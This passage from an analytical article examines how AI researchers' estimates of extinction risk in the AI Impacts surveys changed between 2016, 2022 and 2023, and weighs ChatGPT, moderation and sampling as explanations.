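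But while the top rating fell by 8 points, the second-highest rose by 4. Together they fell from 58 percent in 2022 to 54 percent in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the top rating also meant comparing Russell's problem with everything else "in the field". A researcher who spent 2023 trying to stop chatbots from inventing facts might have ranked other problems higher without thinking Russell's any less serious.

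In both years, 57 percent of researchers called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. ChatGPT could have made it look easier, because a system that learns from human writing seems to understand what people mean, not just what they literally ask for. If researchers had drawn that lesson, the share should have fallen.

The small change on misunderstandings was in the opposite direction to what we would expect if researchers had been reassured. Even if all 738 people had answered this question in 2022, a 4-point difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so we can conclude little from it except that there was no large rise.

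The ChatGPT explanation is harder to reconcile with the answers to the direct extinction questions, which barely changed. Those answers could still be consistent with the fall if researchers came to think HLMI was less dangerous but more likely to be built. The direct questions depend on both judgments, so the two changes could have cancelled out.

In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. Even if every respondent was certain that it would exist, HLMI could account for at most 9 points of the 16.2 percent mean on the general extinction question. At least 7 points would have to come from AI short of HLMI, compared with at least 2 in 2022. If the answers reflect a real change in opinion, researchers became less afraid of the most powerful AI and much more afraid of weaker AI. Their views might have changed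 this way, perhaps because of concern about misuse, but that explanation is complicated and nothing else in the surveys supports it.

### Were the answers simply more moderate?

thezvi suggested that researchers were trying to be "more moderate" across the board. AI had become a mainstream subject, so people may have answered with an eye to how they would sound.

The answers to both questions about Russell's problem fit this idea. The share who called it "much harder" than other problems fell from 26 to 21 percent, while the share who called it "harder" rose from 31 to 36 percent, so the combined share stayed at 57 percent. Answers about long-run impact also moved from the worst outcome towards the middle.

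Other answers don't fit the idea that respondents wanted to sound moderate. In both years, about a third said society should prioritise safety research "much more", the strongest option available. The mean probability given to an extremely good outcome fell by only one percentage point. Respondents trying to sound moderate should also have avoided high numbers on the direct extinction questions, but those answers were about as widely spread as before.

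Researchers could also have moderated their answers without being reassured. For example, a researcher might have privately put the risk at 30 percent in both years but written 20 in 2023 because answering 30 had come to seem like taking a side.

### Was 2022 the unusual year?

When the 2016 survey, which had almost the same questions, is included, 2022 looks like the exception, with more concern than in 2016 or 2023.

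| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| Mean, on balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| Mean, more or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Mean, on balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Mean, extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Median, extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median, extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |

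The high mean for the worst outcome in 2022 therefore needs explaining at least as much as the fall.

Much of the rise between 2016 and 2022 came from very high answers. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50 percent grew from 3 to 9 percent, which AI Impacts called the most notable change. At the 2016 rate, about 17 of the 559 people who answered in 2022 would have given such a high probability, but about 50 did. If the 33 extra people had answered 5 percent instead of 50, the 2022 mean would have been 2.7 points lower, more than half of the rise.

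Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 6-point rise in very high answers. About 350 people answered the 2016 questions on when machines would match humans. If about as many answered the long-run impact question, the rise would be four times its standard error.

The alternative to a real rise and fall in worry is that the 2022 survey attracted a few dozen more very worried people than the other surveys did. If there were 33 such people and their average answer was 60 percent, then without them the 2022 mean would have been about 11 percent, and the share of respondents answering at least 10 percent would have been about 45 percent. These extra respondents would therefore explain about 3 of the 5 points that the mean lost by 2023, but only about 3 of the 10 points that the share lost. They would also have raised the 2022 means on the direct extinction questions by about 2.5 points, which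 is close to the largest increase that sampling error could have hidden.

If the 2022 results had come entirely from an unusual group of respondents, though, the 2023 answers should have gone back to their 2016 levels, but they did not fully return. The median for an extremely good outcome halved to 10 percent between 2016 and 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The mean for "on balance bad" and the support for safety research also stayed near their 2022 levels. Good outcomes led bad ones by 34 points in 2016, 19 in 2022 and 25 in 2023, so researchers regained less than half of the optimism they had lost.

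In March 2023, AI Impacts wrote that it had usually offered money for completing the 2022 survey, and $50 in the final round. That also makes payment a weaker explanation for why the 2022 respondents might have been unusual than if it had paid nothing. Some people in earlier rounds may have received less, so payment may still have differed between the years.

### The 2019 survey and the matched panel

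In 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take a separate survey, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, lower than in any of the AI Impacts surveys.

The medians were 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022, but the 2019 figure may not be comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data is not directly comparable with its own. If the figures were comparable, they would show concern recovering in 2022. The 2 percent is a reason to doubt that opinion stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, but it can't show which way opinion moved.

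In a 2022 survey of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This suggests that serious concern that year was not limited to the people who answered the AI Impacts survey. But agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible is different from giving it a probability, and only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target group took part.

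Asking the same people twice would give the best evidence on whether 2022 was unusual. In 2022, AI Impacts set out to do this with everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, a group it called a matched panel.

If panel members gave higher answers in 2022 than in 2016, at least some of the rise was a real change of mind. If their answers stayed the same while the mean in the main survey rose, the likelier cause would be a change in who responded. The AI Impacts page on the 2022 results describes the panel but gives no results from it, and Grace and colleagues report none in the journal paper.

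The panel's answers all predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether it reassured anyone. Testing this would require a second panel of people who answered in both 2022 and 2023.

### Stability or decline

AI Impacts has mostly described the answers about risk as stable. In its FAQ, it writes that respondents gave "fairly consistent answers" about very bad outcomes across the three surveys from 2016 to 2023, with a median of at least 5 percent each time. When it announced the 2023 results, it described support for safety research as "much like 2022".

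Respondents' answers about risk don't support a report by the technology news site VentureBeat that many researchers were "increasingly concerned" by AI's rapid progress. Many respondents were concerned about false information and other harms, but AI Impacts first asked about those in 2023, so nobody can tell whether that concern had grown.

On Manifold's page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), people and automated accounts bet play money on the median in the next survey. Several of the automated accounts noted that the mean had dropped but bet that the median would stay at 5%, because so many people choose that number for a small but real risk.

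AI Impacts mainly aims to show that concern about extinction is common among researchers, and the stable median is a reasonable figure to emphasise for that purpose. But a stable median doesn't justify calling answers about risk consistent without mentioning that the mean rose by half and then fell back.

### The 2024 survey

As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published its 2024 survey results. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the person who set up the Manifold market was waiting for them in March 2026.

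Researchers who need a figure still use the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 people who answered the survey's general extinction question.

The 2024 answers would help show which year was unusual, since AI Impacts keeps nearly all its questions the same. A mean near 14 percent for an extremely bad outcome would suggest that 2023 was a temporary low. A mean near 9 percent would fit a lasting change of opinion and an unusual 2022 sample equally well, and also an effect of question order if AI Impacts kept the 2023 order.

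More recent surveys by other groups can't fill the gap. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35 percent chose a slower rate and 39 percent a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but neither question distinguishes concern about extinction from other reasons to favour a slowdown, such as unemployment or cyberattacks.
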